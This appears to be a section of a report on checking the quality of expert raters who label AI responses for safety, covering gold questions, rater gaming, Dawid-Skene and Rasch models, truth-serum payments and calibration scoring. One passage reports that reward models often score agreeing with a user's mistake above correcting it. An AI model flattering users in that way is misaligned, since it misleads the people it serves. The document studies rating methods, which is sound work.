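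Le and colleagues gave five groups of workers different mixes of gold questions. The share whose correct answer was "not matching" ranged from 8% to 84%, compared with about 83% of the ordinary results. Individual workers were most accurate (79%) when the gold questions had a similar mix of answers to the ordinary results. But the majority vote was most accurate (87.67%) when "matching" and "not matching" were about equally common among the gold questions. With the realistic mix, it was only 85% accurate, and labelling everything "not matching" would have scored 82.67%. Workers apparently learned which answer was common and favoured it. No group had more than 37 trained workers, though, so the difference between 85% and 87.67% could be due to chance.

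An even mix also makes it easier to notice raters who miss rare dangers. Suppose a physician recognises every safe reply but misses 30% of the unsafe ones. If two of the ten weekly gold questions are unsafe, the physician has a 91% chance of getting at least nine right in a given week. If five are unsafe, that chance falls to 53%. The extra unsafe questions barely change the work as a whole. If 5% of the 190 ordinary replies are unsafe, five unsafe gold questions raise the unsafe share of all 200 items only to about 7%.

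Experts are expensive, so developers look for ways to produce gold questions without writing each one by hand. Oleson and colleagues (2011) proposed auditing past work to find common mistakes, then adding those mistakes to correct data to create new questions. A reply with a verified dose could become several gold questions, each with a different dosing error. Other gold questions need other kinds of errors, or raters will learn to check the dose and skim everything else.

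Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *How Many Workers to Ask?*, used raters' own answers to create gold questions. Their system starts with a few known answers, learns which raters are reliable and sends them new items. It keeps asking until one answer has a large enough lead. In the simplest version, with two possible answers, it stops after t raters if

|votes for A − votes for B| ≥ C√t − εt

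C and ε control how cautious the rule is. With C = 2 and ε = 0.2, three unanimous raters are enough, but if one of the first three disagrees, the next three must all side with the majority. This works for routine items, but if most experts share a mistaken belief, the system will record it as the reference answer.

### What ten questions a week can reveal

Suppose a rater who is normally right 95% of the time slips to 80%, and the developer expects at least nine of the ten weekly gold questions to be right. The chance that the rater still passes is

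P(at least 9 right) = 10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁰ = 0.268 + 0.107 = 0.376

The rater therefore passes in about 38% of weeks and gets about 38 of the 190 ordinary labels wrong each week. The chance of passing two weeks in a row is 14%.

| Requirement | 80% rater passes | 95% rater fails |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 in one week | 38% | 9% |
| 10 of 10 in one week | 11% | 40% |
| 36 of 40 over four weeks | 8% | 5% |

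If the developer required a perfect score, it would wrongly flag the good rater in two weeks out of five. Combining four weeks of results reduces both kinds of error, but by then the weaker rater has produced about 150 wrong labels. The developer could get the same precision in one week with 40 gold questions, which would take a fifth of the rater's time.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a person provides, or about 14 for 200 labels. The rule comes from research on estimating quantities such as prices, so it is only a rough guide for safety labels. A single bad week justifies reviewing a rater's recent work but is weak grounds for dismissal.

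### When raters adjust their effort to the test

In these calculations, a rater's accuracy is fixed. Liu and colleagues studied what happens when raters know the rules and choose how hard to work. In their model, a company pays a base wage plus a bonus if the rater passes a test on n gold questions. The company cannot see how hard the rater works. The rater weighs the expected pay against the effort of working carefully, so the company has to consider how the rater will respond when it sets the bonus and the pass mark.

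Liu and colleagues compared this with an ideal arrangement in which the company could see effort and pay for it directly. The company's loss is the amount by which it does worse than in the ideal. Under the best bonus rule, the loss shrinks at a rate of about

1 / √(n log n)

Going from 10 to 100 gold questions divides this expression by about 4.5. In ordinary testing, where the person's effort stays the same, the chance of error shrinks exponentially with the number of questions. For example, if it halved with every ten extra questions, it would fall by a factor of 512 over the same range.

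The rate is slow because raters can also judge more accurately how little effort is enough when the test is more precise. Suppose the bonus requires 90% of the gold questions to be right. With ten questions, a rater who eases off from 95% accuracy to 92% cuts the chance of a bonus from 91% to 81%. With 1,000 questions, the chance falls only from nearly 100% to 99%, so the rater has little reason to stay at 95%. The company could raise the pass mark to 94%, but a rater who stayed at 95% would then miss the bonus about 7% of the time through bad luck. In the model, raters dislike risk, so the company has to pay them extra to accept it.

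Real raters don't know their own accuracy this precisely, and many physicians would try to protect patients without a bonus. The exact rate therefore matters less than the general point that adding gold questions may improve effort more slowly than you would expect from ordinary statistics. Liu and colleagues also considered paying for each gold question instead of one bonus for passing. The loss then shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, but the company has less control over how much effort raters make.

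Bonuses can also fail when guaranteed pay is low. Hettiachchi and colleagues paid crowd workers to draw boxes around faces in photographs. One group got a small fixed payment and a bonus for each face they marked correctly. Their boxes overlapped the correct ones by 59.5% on average, compared with 73.7% for workers on ordinary pay. The researchers suggest that workers were unwilling to put effort into a task with so little guaranteed pay.

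### An experiment with disguised questions

Liu and colleagues use their model to derive two rules for choosing gold questions. First, the answer should be highly certain, because otherwise a wrong answer could reflect either carelessness or a reasonable difference of opinion. One unsuitable question they give as an example asks for the history of the bed and offers two competent answers. Second, gold questions should have the same format as ordinary work and come from the same kind of material, so that raters treat both alike.

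To find suitable items, they had a reward model estimate which response people would prefer and selected the comparisons it was most certain about. On most of six public datasets, the model matched the recorded preference in more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons it was most certain about. They suggest using from a few tens to a hundred such items and say that experts can check the selection. That check is important for safety work because a reward model can be wrong even when it is certain. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it.

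They tested the format rule with 90 participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. Each participant compared nine pairs of responses and chose the safer response in each pair. Two of the nine were gold questions, and participants got a bonus worth half their base pay only if they answered both correctly. For 45 participants, the gold questions looked like the others. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added sentence telling them which response to select. Survey researchers often use instructions like this to check attention.

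| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven, both gold right | Accuracy on the other seven, at least one gold wrong | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 |

The disguised questions separated careful participants from careless ones somewhat better than the instructions did. An instruction also tests whether people follow it, not how well they judge responses. One instruction was to choose a response with tips for humiliating a former partner, although the task was to pick the safer response.

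The difference between the two gaps is only about four points, and with 45 people per group it could easily be due to chance. Everyone could earn a bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether bonuses improve work. The seven ordinary questions also had fairly clear answers, and disguised gold questions may be much worse at predicting who will judge a difficult medical reply well.

### Easy questions miss weak expertise

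Test questions chosen because their answers are certain tend to be easy. Abraham and colleagues examined 250,000 answers by 3,000 workers on Microsoft's internal crowdsourcing platform. They divided the workers into nine groups by error rate and the items into nine groups by difficulty. On the easiest items, the worst group's error rate was only 4 percentage points above the best group's. On the hardest items, the difference was 50 points.

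These figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because the researchers used the same answers to form the groups and to compare them. They also treated the majority answer as correct, so a worker who knew better than the majority would have counted as wrong. But the basic pattern is plausible for experts too. Almost any attentive physician will reject a reply that encourages an overdose, while fewer will notice that a reply about chest pain doesn't ask about a crucial symptom.

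Suppose two physicians both get 99% of easy items right, but one gets 90% of hard items right and the other only 60%. If all ten gold questions are easy, both physicians have a 99.6% chance of getting at least nine right. If five of the ten are hard, the stronger physician's chance is 90% and the weaker one's is 32%.

A developer should therefore include questions that are hard to answer but easy to verify, such as a reply with one planted drug interaction or a legal memo that relies on an overturned case. Reporting scores on easy and hard questions separately also helps. A rater who misses easy questions may be rushing, while one who misses only the hard ones probably needs training or a narrower certificate.

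### When raters recognise or share the questions

Gold questions are expensive, so developers reuse them, and the repetition lets workers identify them. *All That Glitters is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) describes the usual settings on one large crowdsourcing platform. Workers start with a quiz of ten gold questions, and each later page of ten items includes one gold question. Workers must keep their accuracy on gold questions at 70% or higher. An ordinary item may go to only three workers, while a gold question goes to many, so workers can identify the gold questions by comparing which items they received.

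Checco and colleagues simulated this kind of cooperation using records of two real projects. In the larger one, with 230 workers, people who shared information could skip about half the questions. Their average accuracy fell by about 4% but stayed above 70%. In some versions of the smaller project, workers could skip four-fifths of the questions. These results assume everybody cooperates. If only a tenth of the workers did, they would save almost no time.

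Expert projects probably differ from these in ways that both lower and raise the risk of raters sharing gold questions. A small group of psychiatrists on long contracts may have more to lose by cheating, but they may also know each other and unintentionally reveal a gold question by discussing a memorable case.

The obvious remedy is a larger supply of questions. Suppose 50 raters each see ten gold questions a week. The developer needs ten new questions a week if everyone gets the same ten, but 100 if no more than five raters may see each one. For one of their crowdsourced projects, Checco and colleagues estimated that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost.

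Two other remedies look less promising. Collecting more ratings for each ordinary item makes the gold questions stand out less, but this had limited benefit in the simulations. Penalising quick answers can punish good workers who happen to be fast. Checco et al., in *Quality Control Attack Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, concluded that the most common countermeasures do not work in practical conditions. Keeping the same workers for longer should help, though, because the developer needs fewer entry quizzes and can show each person different questions. This suits expert work well, since long-serving raters also have more time to learn the rubric.

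Developers should also retire questions before they become familiar. Google's *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units*, a patent application, describes a system that continually removes older questions and those that prove too subjective from its gold set. Placing gold questions at random, instead of one on every page, makes them harder to predict. A developer can also compare scores on old and new questions of similar difficulty. If a rater does much better on the old ones, those may have leaked.

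### When the reference answer is wrong

A wrong reference answer penalises the raters who know better. Suppose one in ten reference answers on a yes/no task is wrong. A rater who is right 95% of the time will match the recorded answer only 86% of the time:

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

The rater's chance of matching at least nine of ten then falls from 91% to 58%. If the developer also explains each "mistake", the explanations will teach raters the wrong answer, and a bonus will reward those who accept it. Experienced raters may start guessing what the developer wants instead of saying what they believe.

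Errors like these are a risk when developers borrow labels from existing datasets. Croft and colleagues judged only about 54% of the "vulnerable" labels in one collection of software flaws to be correct. Each item also needs a date and a record of the evidence behind it, so the developer can recheck it when a guideline, a statute or its own policy changes.

Raters should be able to appeal an answer they dispute by writing a short reason. An expert who did not help write the question can then review the appeal without knowing the rater's overall score. If the appeal succeeds, the developer should correct everyone's score on that question and withdraw any feedback based on it. Some raters will miss an error in the reference answer or not bother to appeal, so the developer should also suspend any question where the answers of several of its strongest raters don't match the reference answer.

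If the review shows that competent experts disagree about the answer, the developer should stop scoring the question, as it would in an entry test. Gold questions therefore can't measure how well raters handle contested work, which needs other scoring methods.

### Openly marked questions as teaching

Gold questions can also help raters learn, and they don't have to be secret to do this. Hettiachchi and colleagues tested several ways to improve the face-marking task. Some workers occasionally got a photograph with a known answer, and immediately afterwards saw which faces they had missed and how closely their boxes fitted. This raised the average overlap from 73.7% to 75.5%, and was the only method in that comparison that improved on ordinary practice.

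Workers did better still when they got such questions both at the start and throughout the task, and when the results led to warnings or bonuses. The best version, which also adjusted how often each worker was tested, improved accuracy by 7.5% over work without gold questions. The workers had already qualified for this kind of task, so the feedback helped people who knew the basics. But drawing a box around a face is much simpler than judging medical advice, and the box has a clear correct position.

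Raters who are told which questions count might neglect the others. In a later version of their research, Checco, Bates and Demartini tested this with 244 crowd workers, who decided whether customer reviews mentioned problems with size or fit. When a coloured box marked every gold question in advance, average accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 79.4% for workers who saw no marks. Workers spent more time on the marked questions, but their accuracy on the rest did not fall.

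The workers knew that the task's designer had supplied the marks, so people who cheat in secret might behave differently. The comparison group also did unusually badly on ordinary questions (65.9% correct, compared with 89.7% in an earlier pilot), which may have made the marks look more helpful than they were. Unreliable marks made no clear difference.

Developers can use both kinds of gold question if they keep the two sets separate. A psychiatrist might start each week with a few openly marked examples that explain the reasoning behind each answer, and later answer hidden questions that test the same points with different conversations. Once a developer has explained the answer to a hidden question, it should move that question to the teaching set, because asking the same rater again would only test memory.

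## Can raters be scored when nobody knows the right answer?

Gold questions cover only the part of the work that has reference answers. For the rest, a developer can compare the raters' answers with one another. Someone who often agrees with careful colleagues is probably careful too, and statisticians have turned this idea into methods for scoring raters without an answer key. These methods work well if raters are right more often than wrong and mostly make their mistakes independently, but expert raters may well share many of their mistakes.

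### The Dawid-Skene method

The best-known method comes from medicine, where different clinicians may record different answers for the same patient. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates even when nobody knows the patient's true answer. For safety labels, it works like this:

1. Take the majority's answer on each response as a first guess at the true label.
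2. Compare each rater's answers with these guesses, to estimate how often the rater passes unsafe responses and flags safe ones.
3. Use the error rates to calculate the probability that each response is unsafe.
4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, and stop when the numbers barely change.

Here is step 3 for one response. Physician A, who is right 90% of the time, calls it unsafe. Physicians B and C, who are each right 60% of the time, call it safe. If safe and unsafe responses are equally common, the two possibilities have these weights:

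unsafe: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072

safe: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018

The probability that the response is unsafe is 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018) = 0.80, so A's rating outweighs the majority's. If only 10% of responses are unsafe, the weights become 0.0144 and 0.0324, and the probability falls to about 0.31. The method then labels the response safe, although its risk is about three times the 10% average and would justify another look.

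When the method returns to step 2, a response with a 0.80 probability of being unsafe counts as 0.8 of an unsafe response and 0.2 of a safe one. Suppose a rater flagged two responses with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.95 and passed two with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05. The estimated share of unsafe responses that this rater catches is (0.80 + 0.95) / (0.80 + 0.95 + 0.30 + 0.05), or 83%. The method averages the probabilities across all responses to get a new estimate of how common unsafe responses are.

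It may seem odd that the method can discover that A is the best of the three. The evidence is in how often each pair agrees. With these accuracies, A agrees with B on 58% of responses and with C on 58%, while B and C agree on only 52%. If errors are independent and equally likely on safe and unsafe responses, then for two raters with accuracies a and b

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

The three pairs give 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the two values for pairs that include A and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64, so a = 0.9. Two raters are not enough, because one agreement rate cannot determine two accuracies. The equations also fit raters who are right only 10%, 40% and 40% of the time, so the developer has to assume the group does better than chance.

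Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure" in their abstract. In this example, the first comparison with the majority gives A a score of 82% and B and C scores of 76%. A's vote outweighs the other two combined only after about five more rounds. The developer also needs many responses that the same raters have judged. If two raters have 400 responses in common, their agreement rate has a margin of error of about five percentage points, which is more than the gap between 52% and chance.

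### Dawid-Skene on AI preference data

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to MultiPref, a public set of 10,461 comparisons of AI responses by 227 annotators, some of them experts. Each annotator could prefer either response or call a tie. The researchers estimated each annotator's accuracy for each of the three possible true answers and averaged the results, so random guessing would score about 0.33. The mean score was 0.646, and most annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8.

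A few raters scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled very few comparisons. A developer that dismissed everyone below 0.4 would therefore have removed people it knew almost nothing about. Each score needs a margin of error and should be based on a minimum number of items.

The researchers then trained models on the estimated labels, giving more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agreed. A small Llama model had a 46.6% win rate on the Arena-Hard test, compared with 43.7% after training on ordinary combined votes and 42.5% when the new method was used without the reliability estimates. A Qwen model did slightly worse on the same test with the new method (77.1% instead of 78.2%) but better on another test.

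Part of the benefit probably came from discarding unclear comparisons. The method classified 29% of MultiPref as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary voting, and dropped them from training. Just removing the comparisons that annotators felt least sure about raised the Llama model's score to 45.2%, about half the full gain. The tests also rely on AI judges, so they show that the labels were useful for training but not that the high-scoring annotators were the accurate ones.

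The researchers had no annotator identities for a second dataset, HelpSteer2, so they treated each rating position in the record as one annotator. The six positions scored from 0.479 to 0.699, but each may include ratings from several people. A developer can't use such scores to decide whom to retrain, so it should store a rater ID with every judgement.

The method can unfairly penalise someone who labels many ambiguous comparisons, although Huang and colleagues argue that it does not. An uncertain label softens the penalty, but the basic method treats all responses with the same true label as equally hard. If one psychiatrist gets the borderline conversations and another the obvious ones, the first will probably look worse.

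### Separating strict raters from hard items

Many-facet Rasch models, which testing organisations use for essays and interviews, deal with a related problem. They estimate the quality of the work, the difficulty of each criterion and the severity of each rater on a single scale. The version in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which covers human and AI ratings of summaries, is

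ln(P(score k + 1) / P(score k)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the rater's severity, δ is the difficulty of scoring high on that criterion, and τ is the difficulty of moving from score k to the next higher score.

Suppose a response with a quality θ of 1 is judged on a yes/no criterion, and both δ and τ are 0. A lenient rater with a severity of −1 passes it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 88%. A strict rater with a severity of 1 passes it half the time. A pass from the strict rater is therefore better evidence of quality, and the model adjusts for this when it estimates θ.

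The adjustment helps when raters differ mainly in strictness, as the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did on boundaries. Psychiatrist C was strict on boundaries but lenient on harm, so the model would need a separate severity for each factor. The adjustment would help very little in HealthBench, where physicians' general strictness hardly mattered.

Severity is also different from accuracy, since a rater who guesses may have average severity. To find such raters, the developer compares each rater's scores with those the model predicts and looks for unusually large gaps. A large gap can also mean the rater noticed something everyone else missed, so it is a reason to read the ratings rather than discard them.

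Rasch models can also expose a faulty rating scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine AI models rate social media comments on a ten-question hate speech survey that 11,143 people had already used. On the question about violence, the AI raters agreed well (alpha = 0.758), so a developer who checked only alpha would have kept the five-point scale. But the steps between the answers were out of order. "Strongly agree" should require a more extreme comment than "agree", and in the models' ratings it did not always.

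### Raters need work in common

A Rasch model can separate raters' severity from the quality of what they rate only if the ratings connect the raters to one another. *Subsets.txt*, a help page from Winsteps, which sells Rasch software, gives an example in which each pair of judges scores a separate group of people. Betty gets the highest score, but nobody can tell whether she was the best candidate or had the most lenient judges.

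Judges can be connected by relatively few ratings. In Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs*, 32 people each write three essays and 12 judges read eight essays each. Every essay gets a single rating, for a total of 96, or 8% of the ratings needed for every judge to read every essay. The model can still compare all the judges because each person's essays go to different judges, though the estimates are imprecise.

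This plan depends on treating a writer's ability as the same across essays. AI responses often can't be linked this way, because one model can write an excellent reply and then a dangerous one. If every response has its own quality and only one rating, a low score could equally mean a bad response or a strict rater. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, recommend that when most items get one rating, all raters also score the same linking set. The responses in this set need no reference answers. If 20 physicians rate 500 responses each, and 30 of those are the same for everyone, the linking set takes up 6% of each physician's ratings.

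Plans for overlap can also fail. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* describes raters who were supposed to rotate partners but never did, which split the data into groups that can't be compared with each other. It advises analysing the first ratings as soon as they arrive, while there is still time to change the assignments.

### Do accurate people resemble one another?

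Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, tested something much simpler, which was to measure how often each person agrees with everyone else. If one person is right with probability p and another with probability q, and their errors are independent, they should agree on a yes/no question with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the other raters are right 80% of the time, a rater who is right 90% of the time will agree with them on 74% of cases, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 56%. But if the others are right only 40% of the time, the figures become 42% and 48%, and the less accurate rater looks better. Scoring raters by agreement therefore requires that the rest of the group be right more often than wrong.

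The researchers checked this against medical cases with known outcomes:

| Dataset | Doctors | Cases | With cancer | Correlation between similarity and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 27 | 0.56 |
| Skin images | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 27 | 0.83 |

These are rank correlations, so 1 would mean that ranking the doctors by similarity also ranked them perfectly by accuracy. The accurate doctors tended to agree with each other, while the inaccurate ones made different mistakes. The researchers also chose doctors by their similarity on some cases and tested them on others. About 20 to 30 decisions were enough to pick out people who did better than average on the new cases.

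That is impressive for a method that needs no answers and hardly any mathematics, but the relationship held only for cases that the majority got right. In "wicked" cases, where most people were wrong, agreeing with others did not indicate accuracy. Those may be the cases where a developer most needs an expert.

Agreement scores can also reward careless raters when unsafe responses are rare. Suppose 5% of responses are unsafe and most raters are right 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe ones. Two of these raters will agree on 82% of responses. A rater who marks everything as safe without reading it will agree with them on 86%, and so will score higher than they do. The developer can avoid this by measuring agreement on a sample in which about half the responses are likely to be unsafe. The Dawid-Skene method is also less prone to this problem because it estimates each rater's errors on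 safe and unsafe responses separately.

Some careless raters can be spotted from their own answers alone. Ba, Mancenido and colleagues (2024), in *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection*, look for people who always choose one answer, repeat a pattern or guess at random. One of their tools measures how each answer depends on the one before it. If the responses arrive in random order, a physician's label for one should barely help predict the label for the next, so a strict alternation of "safe" and "unsafe" is suspicious.

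### Can payment make raters honest?

These methods assume that raters are trying. In 2004 the behavioural scientist Drazen Prelec proposed a payment rule, the Bayesian truth serum, to encourage honest answers to questions with no known answer. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give it. The rule pays for accurate predictions and for answers that are "surprisingly common", meaning more common than people predicted.

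The rule assumes that holding an opinion makes you expect it to be more common. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example that can apply to safety labels. A rater who thinks a response is unsafe expects 76% of others to agree, while a rater who thinks it is safe expects 34% to call it unsafe. In a very large group, a rater who thinks the response is unsafe expects to score ln(0.764 / 0.631) = 0.191 for answering "unsafe", where 0.631 is the combined prediction of the others, and −0.243 for answering "safe".

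With three raters, the same rule fails. The honest rater expects to score −0.450, while the one who lies about the label expects 0.298. Three answers are too few for "surprisingly common" to mean much, and the rule could reward experts on a small panel for giving misleading answers.

Witkowski and Parkes fixed the rule for yes/no questions with at least three raters. Their version takes a second rater's prediction, raises it if the first rater answered "unsafe" or lowers it if the first rater answered "safe", and scores the result against a third rater's answer. In the example, the expected label score is now 0.79 for answering honestly and 0.66 for lying. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) lists later versions that also handle questions with more than two answers.

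Even the repaired rule suits expert panels poorly. It assumes all raters start with the same beliefs about how their colleagues will answer, which is unlikely for psychiatrists with different clinical outlooks. Raters also have to make a prediction for every response, which takes up expensive expert time. And the rule rewards honesty rather than knowledge, so a physician who sincerely follows an outdated guideline can score well.

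Scoring raters against each other can also fail to reward effort. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) examined payment rules of this kind in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. These rules can make honest, careful work worthwhile if everyone else is careful, but they also allow an outcome in which nobody makes the effort and nobody gains by being the first to start. For instance, if everyone flagged long responses and passed short ones without reading them, they would agree perfectly, and a rater who read the responses would lose money.

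The journal version of that work, *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth* (2019), considers a simpler scheme. A trusted evaluator checks a random part of each person's work, and pay for that part depends on agreement with the evaluator. Unchecked work earns a fixed amount. This scheme gave stronger guarantees of effort than a large set of more complex peer-prediction rules and needed fewer trusted evaluations. A developer with a small panel would do better to spend its money on these checks than on a truth serum.

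### When everyone makes the same mistake

The central objection to learning from agreement is that raters can agree on a wrong answer, and agreement alone doesn't distinguish it from a right one. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains that the Dawid-Skene method assumes one rater's answer doesn't help predict another's once the true label is known. Physicians trained under the same guideline do not fit that assumption.

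Suppose new evidence shows that a previously forbidden drug combination is acceptable. Physicians A, B and C still flag every response that recommends it, while D has read the evidence and passes them. If the method estimates that A, B and C are each 95% accurate and D is 70% accurate, and safe and unsafe responses are equally common, it will calculate a probability above 99.9% that the response is unsafe. It will then lower D's score for disagreeing. The method has counted one old rule as three separate pieces of evidence. Counting the rule once would reduce the probability to 89%, but the method would still wrongly rate the response as more likely unsafe than safe.

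Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges will both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two judges each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, they will both accept 1% of them. With each judge's accuracy unchanged, this rises to 3.7% if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, and to 10% if they make identical errors.

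In tests of pairs drawn from 15 AI models, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. Human experts may do much better, but nobody could tell from their agreement alone. In one analysis, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Recruiting physicians from different hospitals might similarly help less than a developer hopes if each physician still makes many errors.

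Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove, without any labels, that models share some errors. They asked each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models each accept both, they share a mistake. A developer could adapt this by showing physicians two responses that give incompatible dose limits, one weeks after the other. But the check misses people who consistently believe the wrong thing, like A, B and C.

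One partial remedy for the lone expert is to choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Kurvers and colleagues note that Prelec and others have had some success with this method on wicked cases. If three of ten physicians know about the new evidence, they may expect only 25% of the group to pass the response, while the other seven expect 5%. The average prediction is 11%, but 30% actually pass it, so the method picks the correct answer. In a panel of three, though, one careless vote is 33% of the total and would often look surprisingly popular too. Small panels can therefore treat a surprisingly popular answer as a reason to investigate, but not as proof that the answer is correct.

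The objection is even stronger when the question has no single right answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions the common assumption that combining conflicting judgements recovers a true signal, since some raters may have only a weak preference or none. The Dawid-Skene method will still produce a "true" label and give a low reliability score to a psychiatrist with a defensible minority view. Developers have differed over whether to select raters by agreement. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI did so in its 2022 work, whereas Anthropic's work that year on helpful and harmless assistants did not, apart from banning a few crowdworkers whose data was very poor.

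### Anchoring the estimates to verified answers

A modest number of verified responses can correct much of this. In the Dawid-Skene method, the developer fixes the probability for a verified response at 0 or 1 in every round, so the raters' majority cannot change it. If D is right on 18 of 20 verified responses about the drug combination, and A, B and C are each right on only two, the method will estimate that D is the most accurate rater on this subject.

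But it has to estimate accuracy for that subject separately. If the 20 responses are mixed with 980 routine ones on which all four physicians do well, the problem will barely change the overall error rate. Developers should therefore put anchors where a shared mistake is most likely, such as on guidelines that have recently changed. Twenty items also give only a rough estimate, since a score of 18 out of 20 is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

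*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to set the starting values for a Dawid-Skene estimate of two AI labellers' accuracy. The estimate needed some outside information because the accuracy of each labeller can't be determined from the agreement between only two. But starting values constrain the estimate less than fixed labels do, since later rounds of estimation can move away from them.

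In Rasch models, an anchor fixes the scale. Sachdeva and Boudol held the comment scores and question difficulties at values from the human ratings, then estimated only how the AI raters differed. This makes a new rater comparable with the original group, but the original group may still be wrong, so the anchors should be based on stronger evidence than popular opinion where possible.

Real outcomes are the most reliable basis for scoring raters, but they are available for only an unrepresentative part of the work. If a developer investigates only the responses that someone flagged, it will never find a danger that everyone missed. It also needs to verify a random sample of the responses that every rater passed. If it checks 100 and finds no mistakes, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the unanimous passes are wrong. If there are 50,000 such responses, up to 1,500 could still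 be unsafe.

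## Do raters know when they are likely to be wrong?

A developer can't verify every rating, but raters may know which of their own ratings are doubtful. If they do, the developer can get second opinions on only those ratings. Calibration is the match between a rater's stated confidence and how often the rater is right. It has little to do with norming sessions, which many companies call calibration sessions.

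### Testing calibration

In a calibration test, the rater gives a label and the probability that it is right. For a yes/no label, this runs from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. The developer groups the items that have reference answers by stated confidence, then checks how many the rater got right in each group. Suppose a physician labels 200 such responses:

| Stated confidence | Responses | Right | Share right |
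|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% |

This physician is overconfident. The shortfall in the middle row could be bad luck, but in the bottom row the physician expected five mistakes and made 20, which is too many to be chance. At ten gold questions a week, collecting this much data would take 20 weeks, so the test suits long contracts better than short ones.

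A rater can be well calibrated and still give confidence ratings that don't show which answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose a rater gets 90% of the easier half of responses right and 50% of the harder half, or 70% overall. If the rater reports 70% confidence every time, their average confidence matches their accuracy, but the developer can't tell which half the rater is guessing on. Telling hard items from easy ones is a separate skill, called discrimination.

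A rater who reports 99% confidence on the easier half of the items and 80% on the harder half is badly overconfident but good at telling which judgments are more likely to be wrong. The developer can correct the overconfidence by treating the rater's "80%" as 50%. If a rater reports the same confidence every time, no correction can identify the judgments more likely to be wrong.

### The Brier score

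The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the rater was right and 0 if not. Lower is better. A rater who is right 70% of the time and always says 90% can expect to score

0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

Saying 70% instead gives 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. In general, if the true chance of being right is p and the rater says s, the expected score is

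p(1 − p) + (s − p)²

The rater can't change the first part without becoming more accurate. The second part is smallest when s equals p, so the rater gets the best expected score by being honest. Many other rules lack this property. If the developer used the plain gap instead of its square, the same rater would expect a score of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so they would do better by claiming certainty.

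The table compares four raters who are all right on 90% of the easier half and 50% of the harder half.

| Stated confidence | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 90% on the easier half, 50% on the harder half | 0.17 |
| 70% on everything | 0.21 |
| 99% on the easier half, 80% on the harder half | 0.22 |
| 90% on everything | 0.25 |

The third rater scores slightly worse than the second, but the third rater's confidence is more useful once the developer has corrected it. The developer should therefore look at the groups as well as the total. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe another weakness of adding up scores item by item. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 per item whether they are right on half the items or all of them.

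### Cooke's classical model

Engineers and scientists have tested experts' confidence for decades, mostly to estimate risks that nobody can measure directly, such as those from volcanoes or nuclear accidents. In the classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed in 1988, experts estimate unknown quantities, usually by giving a middle value and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the truth. They also answer test questions from their own field in the same way, and the analysts know the answers to these or will soon learn them.

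The first of the model's two scores measures calibration, which Cooke calls statistical accuracy. If an expert gives 90% ranges for ten quantities, about one true value should fall outside its range. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, calculate that a well-calibrated expert would have three or more outside with probability 0.07, and five or more with probability 0.002. The full score also uses the middle values, but works the same way. A score below 0.05 means bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the expert's results.

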